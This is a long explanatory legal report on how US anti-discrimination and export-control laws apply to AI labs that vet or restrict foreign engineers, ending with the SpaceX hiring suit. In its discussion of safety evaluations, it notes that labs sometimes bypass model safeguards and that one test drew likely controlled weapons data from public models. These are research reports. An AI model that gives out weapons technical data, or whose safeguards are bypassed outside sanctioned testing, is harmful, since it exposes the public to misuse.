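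- **A restricted job or workplace.** A security requirement applies to holding the position, or to entering premises where any part of the work takes place.
- **A national-security purpose.** The requirement exists "in the interest of the national security of the United States".
- **A federal source.** The requirement falls under a security programme that operates under a federal statute or an executive order.
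- **A failure to meet it.** The individual has not fulfilled the requirement, or no longer does.

A defence contractor meets all of these conditions when it withdraws an offer because the Pentagon has refused a clearance for a classified job. The executive orders on classified information establish the security programme, and the refusal shows that the applicant has not met its requirement. The exception also extends beyond clearances. Mondaq's *EEOC issues guidance on criminal background checks* quotes an example from aviation, where federal law bars people convicted of certain crimes in the previous ten years from working as airport security screeners.

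A lab's own security policy does not meet the federal-source requirement because it does not operate under a statute or an executive order, even if it serves national security in practice and officials have praised it. Copying the government's clearance guidelines word for word would not change that, because those guidelines apply to decisions by federal agencies.

Official encouragement gives an employer only slightly more support. In an informal staff letter, the EEOC (2004) considered a courier company that the State Department had told to use only US citizens to carry passports. The staff wrote that the company would not violate Title VII if a federal statute or executive order imposed the requirement in the interest of national security, but they did not say that the department's instruction was enough by itself. The letter binds nobody, but it follows the statute's wording. A lab that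 received similar advice from an intelligence agency should therefore ask which statute or order the advice rests on. The June 2026 memorandum on AI partnerships would not help the lab here, just as it does not help under section 1324b.

Export controls are a better candidate because Congress authorised them partly for national-security reasons. A lab would still have to show that the controls stopped the particular person from doing the job.

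Section 703(g) does not mention pay, assignments or access to computer systems. If a lab keeps an engineer on staff but denies them access to the model weights because of national origin, the exception as written does not apply, even if the restriction comes from a federal programme. A court might decide that the power to dismiss someone implies the power to take this milder step, but that is not in the text. In *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a worker who challenges a transfer under Title VII need show only "some harm" to the terms of employment. An engineer who is taken off the company's most important project could probably meet that standard.

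Another exception in Title VII permits action against members of the Communist Party of the United States and of groups that the Subversive Activities Control Board had ordered to register. That board closed in 1973, and the exception does not extend to the Chinese Communist Party. Title VII does not protect party membership as such, so a lab could ask everyone about it without discriminating on its face. If the lab asked only applicants from China, it would be treating them differently because of their national origin.

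### Egan and the courts' deference on clearances

*Department of the Navy v. Egan* arose from the dismissal of Thomas Egan, a civilian worker at a naval base that refitted submarines. The Navy refused him a security clearance because of his criminal convictions and past drinking. According to FELTG's *Security Clearances as Conditions of Employment*, he responded with good references from supervisors but lost his appeal within the Navy, then lost his job in 1983 because it required a clearance. The official who first heard his case at the Merit Systems Protection Board thought the Navy had to justify the denial. The Supreme Court disagreed in 1988, saying that a clearance decision is a prediction about someone's future behaviour, that the law leaves this prediction to the agency responsible for the secrets, and that outsiders lack the expertise to review it.

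Appeals courts have applied *Egan* to Title VII, although it was not a discrimination case. In an opinion on FindLaw, the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas and neighbouring states, declined jurisdiction over an FBI agent's claim about a clearance. In the D.C. Circuit's *Ryan v. Reno* (1999), four people alleged national-origin discrimination after the government withdrew offers to work as immigration inspectors at Shannon Airport in Ireland. They lost for the same reason. In a statement hosted by FAS, the Justice Department concedes that, under its position, no court can hear such claims.

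This deference has limits. The EEOC will not review the substance of a clearance decision, but in a federal-sector ruling it distinguished such review from examining whether an agency suspended a clearance in a discriminatory manner (EEOC, 2026). In *Rattigan v. Holder* (2012), the D.C. Circuit allowed a narrow claim where employees with a discriminatory or retaliatory motive knowingly report false information about a colleague to the security office.

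Under *Egan*, courts defer less to private employers than to the government, and they do not defer to a lab's own security judgement. Raytheon fired Hossein Zeinali, an engineer of Iranian descent, after the Pentagon refused him a security clearance. He claimed that Raytheon had kept engineers of other origins who also lacked clearances. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled in 2011 that it could decide whether Raytheon's reason was genuine without reviewing the Pentagon's decision. Zeinali still lost for lack of evidence.

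### Section 1981

Section 1981 gives "all persons" the same right to make and enforce contracts "as is enjoyed by white citizens". It began in the Civil Rights Act of 1866, which protected freed slaves. Congress widened it in 1870, largely to protect Chinese immigrants in California from discriminatory state laws. Since 1991 the statute has expressly covered private discrimination at every stage of a contract, including its terms and benefits. An employment agreement is a contract, so the statute applies to access restrictions as well as hiring.

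The statute covers race broadly. In *Saint Francis College v. Al-Khazraji* (1987), the Supreme Court let a professor born in Iraq sue over discrimination based on his Arab ancestry. Place of birth alone is not enough, so an engineer whom a lab rejected for being born in Shanghai would have to show that Chinese ancestry was the reason. That should seldom be difficult unless the engineer has no Chinese ancestry.

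Courts disagree more about whether Section 1981 bars private companies from discriminating against non-citizens. *Espinoza* left the question open because the parties had not raised it in the lower courts. The Fifth Circuit, which includes Texas, held in *Bhandari v. First National Bank of Commerce* (1987) that the statute does not bar such discrimination. The Fourth Circuit, which includes Virginia and Maryland, disagreed in *Duane v. GEICO* (1994). The Second Circuit, which includes New York, also allowed these claims in *Anderson v. Conboy* (1998), relying on the statute's 1991 amendment. That amendment undermines *Bhandari*, but a lab in Texas could still cite the case.

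The Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal trial courts in San Francisco, has held that Section 1981 also protects citizens from bias in favour of foreigners. Purushothaman Rajaram, a naturalised American, alleged that Meta refused to hire him because it preferred visa holders whom it could pay less. A trial judge dismissed the case on the ground that Section 1981 offers citizens no such protection, but the Ninth Circuit reversed in *Rajaram v. Meta Platforms* (2024). It reasoned that if an employer gives non-citizens a better chance of a contract than citizens, the two groups do not have the "same right". The Fifth Circuit had ruled the other way in 1986. The Ninth Circuit's decision allowed Rajaram's suit to proceed but did not settle whether Meta had done what he alleged.

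Visa holders count as "persons", so they can bring claims under Section 1981. But many employers reject them while accepting green-card holders, which makes their claims harder to win. In *Resendiz v. Exxon Mobil* (2023), the Fourth Circuit dismissed a claim by an applicant with DACA, a programme of temporary protection for people who came to the country illegally as children. Exxon required permanent permission to work, and the court held that this was not discrimination based on alienage because some non-citizens have that permission. Federal trial judges in New York and California have allowed DACA recipients to sue over similar policies. An H-1B engineer rejected under such a policy therefore has an arguable claim in San Francisco but a weak one in Virginia.

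Section 1981 applies only to intentional discrimination, and the worker must prove that the employer would have acted differently but for race or alienage. That is harder than showing a motivating factor under Title VII. But the worker need not file an EEOC charge, usually has four years to sue and faces no cap on damages. Title VII caps compensatory and punitive damages at $300,000 per worker for the largest employers, excluding back pay.

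### California and New York

California's Fair Employment and Housing Act bans discrimination by race, ancestry and national origin. State regulations also forbid employers to discriminate by immigration status unless they show, by clear and convincing evidence, that federal immigration law requires it. Read literally, this would stop a California lab from refusing all H-1B holders because of their status, even though section 1324b allows that refusal. The rule has a weaker legal basis than the Act's own bans because the Act does not list immigration status as a protected trait. A lab might also argue that it had declined to pay for sponsorship and had not discriminated by status.

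The California Act has its own exception for practices based on "applicable security regulations" of the United States or California. As with section 703(g), a company's private policy does not qualify.

New York State added citizenship and immigration status to its Human Rights Law as protected characteristics in 2022. Employers may verify status, or act on it, where the law requires them to. New York City separately bans such discrimination but allows preferences that federal law expressly permits, such as section 1324b's preference for a citizen over an equally qualified noncitizen. The state's exception refers only to what the law requires, so a Manhattan lab that used this preference could comply with the city's code and still face a state claim.

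| | Title VII | Section 1981 | California | New York State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest employer covered | 15 workers | No minimum | 5 workers | No minimum |
| Origin or ancestry | Both | Ancestry | Both | Both |
| Citizenship or immigration status | Only as a proxy for origin | Alienage, in most courts | Immigration status, by regulation | Both |
| Disparate impact | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
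| Cap on damages | Yes | No | No | No |

### Four screening policies

A lab that refuses to hire any Chinese citizen can best argue that its policy is based on legal obligations and not ancestry. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens to support state intelligence work, and the policy would not exclude someone born in Shanghai who has naturalised as an American, because that person is no longer a Chinese citizen. The lab could also cite *Fortino v. Quasar* (1991), in which the Seventh Circuit distinguished a preference for Japanese citizens from one based on national origin. But a treaty gave Quasar's Japanese parent the right to choose its own executives, and an AI lab has no such treaty right.

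The opposing argument is stronger. China naturalises very few foreigners, so almost all Chinese citizens also have Chinese origins. Farah refused foreigners of every nationality, whereas this lab would accept Canadians and Germans, which resembles the selective hiring that the Court warned about in *Espinoza*. The policy would also exclude Chinese green-card holders and asylees, whom section 1324b usually protects. A court would probably find the policy unlawful unless a federal requirement supported it.

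Refusing to hire naturalised citizens born in China is the easiest case. The lab would be discriminating by birthplace, which is the core meaning of national origin, and also by citizenship status under section 1324b. Neither section 703(g) nor the occupational-qualification exception would make the policy lawful. A sincere belief that the Chinese government puts pressure on people with family in China would not help either, because the policy would still treat everyone born there as a risk without looking at the individual.

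A lab that asks only applicants with Chinese names or Iranian degrees about relatives abroad is treating people differently because of their actual or perceived origin. An applicant who got the job anyway might have no claim for a lost job, but the questions would be useful evidence for someone the lab turned down. A lab can instead ask everyone who will have access to the model weights. It can also ask follow-up questions in response to conduct, such as undisclosed payments from a foreign institute, provided it responds the same way whatever country the institute is in.

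Asking everyone the same foreign-contact questions removes the most obvious form of disparate treatment, but scoring the answers may bring it back. Suppose an applicant loses five points for a parent in Beijing and none for a parent in London. The lab would say it is measuring exposure to coercion, since Chinese officials can reach the parent in Beijing. *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993) gives this argument some support. The Supreme Court held there that an employer who acts on a trait merely correlated with age, in that case years of service, does not necessarily discriminate by age. Similarly, where a relative lives is distinct from the applicant's origin, and an American with no Chinese ancestry would lose the same five points for a spouse living in Beijing.

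The analogy has a weakness, because *Hazen Paper* also left room for claims that an employer used the correlated trait as a stand-in for the protected one. The EEOC's guidance on association adds that penalising someone for a relative's origin is national-origin discrimination. The details of the questionnaire would therefore matter a great deal. Asking where relatives were born, or what nationality they hold, comes close to asking about origin. A lab would get closer to the actual risk by asking whether close relatives live where a hostile government could threaten them, how often the applicant is in touch with them, and whether anyone has tried to use the connection. A lab that treats the answers as a reason for further inquiry is also in a better position than one that automatically rejects people below a certain score.

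Even a carefully designed vetting score would disadvantage immigrants from a few countries more than other people, so a private plaintiff could bring a disparate-impact claim. The lab would need evidence that foreign family ties predict theft or coercion in similar jobs. The government has long asked similar questions for security clearances, which offers some support, but judges have seldom tested whether those questions work because courts defer to agencies. A plaintiff could also propose alternatives with less disparate impact, such as requiring two people to approve any copying of the model weights. If the lab already had such a control and it worked well, the family questions would be harder to justify.

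### The five candidates under these laws

Section 1324b allows the San Francisco lab to prefer the naturalised citizen over the equally qualified Saudi and Afghan applicants, but section 1981 makes that choice legally riskier. Both rejected applicants could argue that they were denied an employment contract because they were not citizens. The lab would answer that Congress specifically allowed the preference in 1986, and that a general nineteenth-century statute should not override it. The lab's reading seems better, but the point is unsettled. The lab could avoid the dispute by choosing on another lawful ground, such as the quality of an interview.

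The naturalised citizen has the widest protection of the five. The lab would break several of these laws if it rejected the citizen because of birthplace or ancestry. Since *Rajaram*, it also risks a Section 1981 suit if it passes over the citizen because a visa holder would be cheaper or more dependent on the company.

The Saudi candidate keeps the rights under Title VII and Section 1981 even if the deadline for naturalisation has passed. A foreign-contact score may hurt the Afghan candidate most, because people who flee a government often leave relatives within its reach. If the lab marks the Afghan candidate down for having a brother in Kabul, it should be ready to show that it would do the same to an American aid worker with a husband there.

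The Canadian and the Chinese citizen both need visas, and the lab has a good argument that federal law lets it reject both for that reason, though the scope of Section 1981 is unsettled. California's regulation makes even this uncertain. Hiring the Canadian and rejecting the Chinese citizen because of nationality is legally much riskier. It may also be poor security, since Canadian citizenship does not show where a person was born or who their relatives are. The Canadian might have grown up in Tehran, and if the lab looked into that history only after hearing an accent, the Canadian would have a national-origin claim too.

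## Foreign persons under export-control law

Section 1324b and Title VII both allow some restrictions that federal law imposes. For a lab without classified contracts, such restrictions are most likely to come from export controls, which can apply even to an engineer who works only in the United States. The export rules' definitions of a foreign person rarely support reserving sensitive work for American citizens, though employers sometimes assume they do.

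### The two regimes

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The EAR cover "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976. The ITAR cover weapons and other defence articles.

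Each agency keeps a list of what it controls. An entry on the Commerce Control List has a classification number and gives the reasons for control, which determine the countries to which exports need a licence. American products not on the list are still subject to the EAR's restrictions on particular users and uses (Cremean, 2025, *AI Export Controls*). The ITAR are stricter, requiring permission to export almost anything on the State Department's Munitions List, even to an ally.

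Both regimes control information as well as objects. The EAR term is "technology" and the ITAR term is "technical data", but both roughly mean information that someone needs to develop, produce or use a listed item. A blueprint can qualify, as can an explanation in casual conversation. An AI lab deals mainly with the EAR, but the ITAR become relevant when its staff test what information a model can give about weapons.

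### Who counts as a foreign person

Under the ITAR (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024), an individual is a U.S. person if he or she is "a lawful permanent resident" or "a protected individual as defined by 8 U.S.C. 1324b(a)(3)". The State Department uses section 1324b's list of protected workers, so citizens, refugees and asylees are all U.S. persons.

The Code of Federal Regulations' definition of *foreign person* covers anyone who is not a permanent resident "or who is not a protected individual". Read literally, that "or" would make every American citizen a foreign person, since citizens are not permanent residents. Agencies and exporters instead treat anyone who is either a permanent resident or a protected individual as a U.S. person.

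The EAR use the same cutoff. An older version, which the University of Washington's *Deemed Export Rule* reproduces, exempted permanent residents and cited the same subsection of the immigration statute for everyone else it exempted. The current definition names citizens explicitly and keeps that citation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* confirm that the rules on sharing technology inside the United States do not apply to naturalised citizens or permanent residents.

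The export-control category of U.S. persons is slightly wider than section 1324b's category of protected individuals, because it sets no deadline for permanent residents to apply for naturalisation. People on study and work visas are foreign persons, as the University of Washington's *Foreign Person* notes, and so are people with pending asylum claims.

An employer that restricts a job to citizens "because of ITAR" has therefore usually misread the rules. Neither regime even forbids employing foreign persons. The employer needs permission before giving them controlled information, and until then it can assign them other work.

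The penalties give employers a reason to exclude foreign persons when in doubt. Congress set the maximum civil penalty for an EAR violation at $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and the government adjusts the $300,000 for inflation. A company can owe this penalty even if the violation was unintentional. The fines for discrimination under section 1324b are far smaller.

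### How a deemed export works

Suppose a lab wants a Brazilian biologist on a work visa to review unpublished instructions for producing Nipah virus. To find out whether this would be a deemed export that needs a licence, the lab would have to answer five questions.

1. **Is the information controlled?** Both regimes exclude information that is already available to the public, under somewhat different tests, and the EAR also exclude "fundamental research". A company's confidential instructions would not ordinarily qualify. Commerce lists Nipah virus, and its controls extend to proprietary information about producing it.
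2. **Would there be a release?** The biologist would read the instructions, which is enough. According to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a demonstration, an oral briefing or a site visit can also release information.
3. **Is the recipient a foreign person?** The biologist has neither a green card nor refugee or asylee status, so the answer is yes.
4. **Which country counts?** The biologist has only ever been a citizen and resident of Brazil, so the release is an export to Brazil.
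5. **Does the export need a licence, and does an exception apply?** Brazil does not belong to the Australia Group, whose members cooperate against chemical and biological weapons and receive easier terms for some biological technology. The lab would probably need a licence.

Some controls on shipments abroad do not extend to employees. As of June 2026, the section of the Code of Federal Regulations titled *Regional stability* exempted deemed exports from its licence requirements for advanced AI chips and the technology behind them. For certain quantum technology and one advanced transistor design, the exemption excluded people whose latest citizenship or permanent residency was in China or another listed country. An employer could therefore show some material to a German chip designer without a licence but would need one to show it to a Chinese colleague. This is one of the few places where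 federal law requires employers to distinguish between foreign nationals by country.

The deemed-export rule, as published on the Bureau of Industry and Security's website, covers the release of "source code (but not object code)". Source code is the version programmers read and edit, and object code is the version a machine runs. Under this rule, an employee who only runs a finished program has not received an export.

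BIS has also long held that letting foreigners use software on an American server is not an export, provided that they cannot download it and receive no code or controlled technology. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* traces this position through several advisory opinions. It says BIS narrowed the position in November 2026, when it restricted large-scale computing services for companies based in China and certain other countries. Under the earlier position, an employee who types questions into a model has not received the model itself, although an answer may contain controlled information. In its June 2026 letter to Anthropic, the Commerce Department treated access to a model as an export.

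### Which nationality counts

When a foreign person has had more than one nationality, BIS looks at the "most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency". The ITAR rule, as CustomsMobile reproduces it, includes "all countries in which the foreign person has held or holds citizenship" and any country of current permanent residency.

If an engineer grew up as an Iranian citizen, became a Canadian citizen and now works in California on a temporary visa, a release to that engineer is an export to Canada under the EAR and to both Canada and Iran under the ITAR. If the engineer later receives a green card, nationality no longer matters under either regime, even though the engineer's family, history and possible loyalties are unchanged.

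Because the EAR relies on a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, BIS generally treats a Chinese citizen who recently became a permanent resident of Canada as Canadian. This can be an odd result if the government is worried about pressure from Beijing, a concern that a different test might address better.

Summaries of these rules are not always reliable. The University of Pittsburgh's *Deemed Exports* states that DDTC looks at a person's country of birth, but the regulation refers to citizenship. The two usually match, but a child born in Kuwait to Indian parents is ordinarily Indian and has never been a Kuwaiti citizen. A lab classifying a foreign person under the ITAR should ask about past and present citizenships instead of inferring them from a birthplace.

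### Applying for a licence

According to Just Security, each licence application under the EAR covers a single foreign person, so a lab can't obtain one licence for all its Chinese researchers. The employer describes the technology and the work, and attaches the person's résumé, which officials examine for signs that the person might divert the technology. Officials can approve the application with conditions, such as compliance with the company's technology control plan. The lab must keep the employee away from the controlled work while the application is pending.

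Before an H-1B worker starts, the employer must certify in the visa petition whether it needs an export licence for the technology the person will use. It can't properly answer unless it has already classified that technology.

*How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) puts the wait for a first licence at a month or more. Both agencies can issue authorisations that last several years and cover repeated transfers to named people, so the delay mainly affects new hires and new projects. A month is still a long wait for a lab that tests a model for only a few weeks before release.

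An employee's nationality affects whether they can receive controlled technology, as well as the paperwork involved. Under the EAR, exceptions let employers share some technology with nationals of partner countries without a licence, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. BIS may still approve a licence application for a Chinese employee.

A Chinese national has little chance of approval under the ITAR. Berkeley Lab's *Export Control Regulatory Agencies* describes DDTC's general policy of denying licences for countries under US arms embargoes, including China. Because the ITAR count former citizenships, the policy also affects a Canadian on a temporary visa who used to be a Chinese citizen. It does not affect a naturalised American born in China, who is a U.S. person.

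Just Security cites section 126.18 of the ITAR as a less categorical approach. It permits certain transfers to employees of other nationalities if their employer screens them for "substantive contacts" with countries of concern, such as regular travel or continuing business ties. However, the section applies to foreign organisations that already have American permission to hold defence data, so a lab in San Francisco could not use it to share technical data with a Chinese employee.

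### The 2025 control on model weights

Until 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had no general control on the weights of AI models. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published five days before President Biden left office, created one. BIS reasoned that trained weights are especially valuable because outsiders can often find or reconstruct a model's architecture and supporting code. It also warned that advanced models could help people without expert knowledge develop chemical or biological weapons.

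The rule gave model weights their own classification, 4E091. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that the classification covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 mathematical operations, and that exporting their weights anywhere required a licence. Officials would normally approve exports to 18 listed countries, or to companies based there, and refuse the rest. The control did not apply to published weights, or to closed models trained with less computation than the most advanced published model, so the threshold would rise as open models improved.

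BIS's rule placed few restrictions on labs' own staff. It exempted deemed exports to "permanent regular employees" of companies with headquarters in the listed countries, which included the United States. An American lab could therefore have given a permanent Chinese employee access to its weights without a licence. The exemption was less likely to cover a foreign tester on a six-week contract, because BIS's definition of a permanent and regular employee generally requires a year's employment or a long-term, full-time commitment to the company.

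This history weakens the claim that a lab must deny foreign employees access to its weights to satisfy export law. Even when BIS set out to control weights worldwide, it judged that American companies could employ foreign nationals to work on them.

Companies were to start complying on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. Commerce acknowledged to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, that the text was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. In its decision, the GAO treated the announced rescission as the start of a process, not a final action. But the law firm Pillsbury reports that the GAO considered the decision not to enforce the rule to be a rule itself under the Congressional Review Act.

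The control is no longer in force. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the framework in an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule also states that the government never enforced the framework. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rescission removed classification 4E091. Older compliance advice may therefore mislead employers. In February 2026, for example, the law firm Buchalter (2026) listed "certain AI model training parameters" among the information that an employer might need permission to share with a foreign employee.

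BIS could bring back a control quickly because the rescission left its statutory authority intact, as *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) suggests that BIS could use a temporary category for emerging technologies it has not yet classified permanently. Entries in that category normally last one year, and BIS can extend them. BIS can also send a company an is-informed letter that requires a licence for named models, as it did to Anthropic in June.

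Unless BIS has sent such a letter, a lab needs a more specific explanation if it tells a Chinese engineer in December 2026 that export law bars access to its weights. It might argue that the weights of a specialised model contain technology required to produce another item on the Commerce list. That would be hard to show for a general-purpose model, which the lab did not build to produce any particular controlled item.

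### When a model's answers are controlled

The legal case for controlling a model's outputs rests on the definitions of technology and technical data. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that these definitions depend on what the information is for, regardless of whether a person or a machine produced it. If a model gives a foreign employee the missing details of a missile guidance system, the employee has received the same information that a stolen manual would contain. The article concludes that the company operating the model is the most plausible exporter, since it decides who can use the model.

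The Law Reform Institute, a nonprofit, tested this possibility on public models from four leading American developers. It asked straightforward questions about several categories of weapons, and an ITAR specialist assessed the answers. Every model produced information that would probably count as technical data in at least one category. The institute did not try to get around the models' safeguards, which suggests that a determined user could obtain more. However, nobody tested the answers by building anything from them, and the institute withheld the weapon categories for safety, so outsiders cannot easily assess its legal judgements.

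The strongest reply is that models learn largely from public text, and neither regime controls information that meets its test for public availability. Just Security accepts that many model answers will qualify for these exclusions. But a model can combine scattered facts into unpublished instructions, and a private answer to one user does not itself make the information public. The ITAR's exclusion is also narrower than the EAR's, so information on a public website may be excluded under the EAR but not under the ITAR.

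The legal argument is persuasive when an answer contains new technical data, but it is less clear how often that happens. Deciding whether a single answer is controlled can take an expert hours, and neither BIS nor DDTC had issued authoritative guidance when the article appeared. A lab therefore has good reason to restrict work designed to produce weapons information, but the argument gives it much less reason to keep foreign employees from using models for ordinary programming.

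Safety evaluations are the clearest case. Before releasing a model, labs ask it for help with each stage of making a biological weapon, sometimes after removing or bypassing its safeguards. Bloomfield and colleagues describe how routine cooperation on these tests could become an export. A Canadian researcher might write prompts that elicit a method for making ricin, which could fall under the EAR. An American contractor might send a British colleague a test protocol that reveals how to weaponise anthrax, which could fall under the ITAR. Each person may need a separate authorisation, and the agencies that administer the two sets of rules use different criteria.

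Allies are only partly exempt from licensing requirements. The EAR require no licence to share some biological technology with nationals of Australia Group countries. The ITAR contain exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia, but these exclude controlled information about biological agents. In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for general authorisations that would let AI companies test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks without individual licences, and described the current rules as an obstacle to safety testing.

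A lab that doesn't want to wait can limit a sensitive evaluation to U.S. persons. Bloomfield and colleagues describe testing by "U.S. citizens only" as one option for labs, but the rules don't require a limit that narrow. A French biologist with a green card and a Syrian chemist with asylum may see the results on the same terms as an American. If the lab excluded them when recruiting for the evaluation team, it could not use export law as a defence to a claim under section 1324b.

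The EAR also restrict U.S. persons, forbidding them to knowingly assist the development of biological weapons anywhere in the world. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that a genuine safety test should not count as assistance, but they want BIS to say so. The restriction applies equally to citizens and permanent residents, so it is no reason to prefer citizens.

### Government contracts that require citizens

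Government contracts can impose a citizenship requirement that the export rules do not. According to the University of Pittsburgh's guidance, U.S. persons may do export-controlled work unless additional restrictions limit it to citizens. Unclassified contracts can include such restrictions too. For instance, a standard clause in Department of Homeland Security contracts bars non-citizens from developing or maintaining the department's computer systems without a waiver.

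If a contract requires only that the lab comply with the ITAR or the EAR, the lab may assign any U.S. person to the work. If the contract requires "U.S. citizens", the lab may rely on section 1324b's contract exception, but only for work on that contract. A manager who requires citizenship when the contract requires only export-control compliance could be acting unlawfully.

A lab that works as a subcontractor should also find out who added a citizenship requirement. If a federal agency imposed it and the main contractor had to pass it on, the exception should apply. If the main contractor added it as a precaution, the lab would have a much weaker defence, because the requirement comes from a private company.

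### The five candidates under export rules

Assuming BIS has not sent the San Francisco lab a letter about its newest model, and the weights do not contain technology for another listed item, the lab needs no export licence to give any of the five candidates access. The answer changes if the engineer will also run weapons-related evaluations.

| Candidate | Status | Controlled biological technology under the EAR | Weapons data under the ITAR |
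|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalised citizen born in China | U.S. person | No licence | No licence |
| Saudi with a green card | U.S. person | No licence | No licence |
| Afghan asylee | U.S. person | No licence | No licence |
| Canadian on a temporary work visa | Foreign person | Depends on the item | DDTC permission needed |
| Chinese citizen on an H-1B visa | Foreign person | Licence probably needed | DDTC would normally refuse |

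The Canadian in the table has never been a citizen of another country. If they had ever been an Iranian citizen, the ITAR's policy of denial would apply to them too. The Saudi and the Afghan need no licence for either kind of work, so the lab cannot cite export law as a reason to choose the naturalised citizen over them.

Whether a lab may cite export control as a reason to reject an engineer who is a Chinese citizen depends on the job. If weapons evaluations are a small part of the work, the lab can assign them to a colleague, and the rules do not prevent the engineer from doing the rest. If the engineer would spend most of the week on ITAR-controlled data, the lab has a legal obstacle and should record which data and which rule create it. A lab that cites export control without having classified anything under the rules risks a jury treating that reason as a pretext for national-origin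 discrimination.

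## The SpaceX suit and other export-control hiring cases

In August 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX for turning away refugees and asylees, whom export rules treat as U.S. persons, like citizens and green-card holders. SpaceX had told applicants for years that export law required it to do so. The case is the best-known attempt to test whether an employer can use export controls to justify a hiring restriction, but it ended in 2025 without a ruling on that question. Several other employers settled similar claims, and their agreements show more clearly what the government expects.

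### The government's case

IER opened its own investigation of SpaceX in May 2020. According to the Justice Department's *Complaint*, the company withheld documents until a federal court enforced a subpoena, and produced them in August 2021. In November 2022 IER told SpaceX that it had found reasonable cause to believe the company had broken the law. IER filed the case on 23 August 2023.

The allegations cover September 2018 to May 2022. In that period, SpaceX published at least 14 job advertisements and other recruiting messages saying that the ITAR allowed it to hire only citizens and permanent residents. In June 2020 its chief executive, Elon Musk, told his roughly 36 million Twitter followers that US law required "at least a green card" to work there. That September, a recruiter repeated the claim in an online careers forum for Georgia Tech students, which had about 700 participants.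 A SpaceX engineer advertised another job in the same forum and wrote "Sadly must be a US citizen", although the job had no such requirement. The department also quoted similar remarks by Musk from 2012 and 2016.

SpaceX's application form asked candidates whether they were citizens or nationals, permanent residents, refugees, asylees or something else, so the company had the information it needed to treat refugees and asylees correctly. Recruiters could see the answers. When they rejected a candidate, they chose a reason from a list of codes that included "not authorized to work/ITAR ineligible". The Justice Department alleged that they repeatedly used this code for refugees and asylees. In August 2021, for example, a recruiter used it to reject an asylee whose experience the hiring manager had described as impressive. In another case, the recruiter chose a neutral code about qualifications,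 but a hiring manager recorded the reason as "not U.S. citizen or green card".

SpaceX made more than 10,000 hires during those years. None was a self-identified refugee, and only one was an asylee who had said so when applying. SpaceX hired that person about four months after it learned of the investigation. It was recruiting cooks, dishwashers and baristas as well as rocket engineers.

These figures mean little without the number of refugees and asylees who applied. SpaceX gave part of that number in its *First Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2023), filed in a separate lawsuit challenging the proceedings. The company reported more than 1,084,000 applications, about 1% of which led to a hire. Its Texas launch site received about 72,000 of them, including some 170 from people who described themselves as refugees or asylees. If the share was the same across the company,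 refugees and asylees sent in roughly 2,500 applications, and at the usual rate SpaceX would have hired about 25 refugees and asylees.

SpaceX said that many people who choose those categories do not have refugee or asylee status. If only one in ten had that status, the expected number of hires would fall to two or three, and a single hire would not be surprising. The hiring figures therefore support the accusation but don't prove it. The reasons recruiters and managers wrote down are stronger evidence.

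The department asked the administrative judge to order SpaceX to stop the practice and to give fair consideration to the people it had rejected or deterred. It also sought jobs and back pay with interest for the qualified victims, and a civil penalty for each person SpaceX had discriminated against. The maximum penalty was then $4,465 per person, so penalties for 500 victims would have totaled at most about $2.2 million. Back pay for engineers could have cost much more.

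### SpaceX's defence

SpaceX denied discriminating. It said it wanted the best candidates whatever their citizenship and had hired hundreds of non-citizens, including some foreign persons for whom it needed special government permission. Hiring hundreds of non-citizens is compatible with the government's figures, because green-card holders are non-citizens too. But the company's data showed that it hired only citizens and permanent residents between September 2018 and September 2020, so it must have hired the foreign persons at other times.

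SpaceX said that export law and some of its government contracts strictly limited whom it could employ. It said that every employee, which would include the cooks, had access to controlled technology. A criminal violation of the ITAR carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million, and a contractor that breaks the rules can also lose its government work. SpaceX added that an order to compensate or hire every self-described refugee or asylee might force it to break export law, because some of them would turn out to be foreign persons.

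Fox Business' *DOJ seeks to drop immigration case against Musk's SpaceX* quotes posts in which Musk defended the company. He wrote that officials or advisers he did not name had repeatedly told SpaceX that hiring anyone without permanent residence would be a crime, and that it could not even hire Canadians. He also posted a Bureau of Prisons job advertisement that required US citizenship, and wrote that the Justice Department should sue itself. The comparison doesn't help SpaceX, because citizenship rules for federal jobs are based on statutes and executive orders, which the legal-requirement exception expressly covers.

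The Heritage Foundation's *Trying To Protect Sensitive Technology, SpaceX Gets Sued Instead* defends the company by arguing that some refugees and asylees come from the hostile countries that export controls are meant to keep from getting American technology, and that checking their backgrounds is often difficult or impossible. The Justice Department maintained that the government vets them thoroughly before giving them status. Heritage's concern may be a reason to change the export rules, but those rules currently allow refugees and asylees access to the technology, and an employer's own judgement about security does not satisfy the exception.

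### Did export law require the restriction?

SpaceX's public statements amount to the following argument:

1. The ITAR control the company's rocket technology.
2. A company may not share controlled technology with a foreign person without government permission.
3. Anyone who is neither a citizen nor a green-card holder is a foreign person.
4. The law therefore required SpaceX to hire only citizens and green-card holders.

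Export-control rules require permission to share rocket technology with foreign persons. Refugees and asylees are U.S. persons under these rules, so it is a mistake to treat everyone without citizenship or a green card as a foreign person. SpaceX conceded in a footnote to its own court filing that refugees and asylees are among the U.S. persons who may receive controlled data without a licence.

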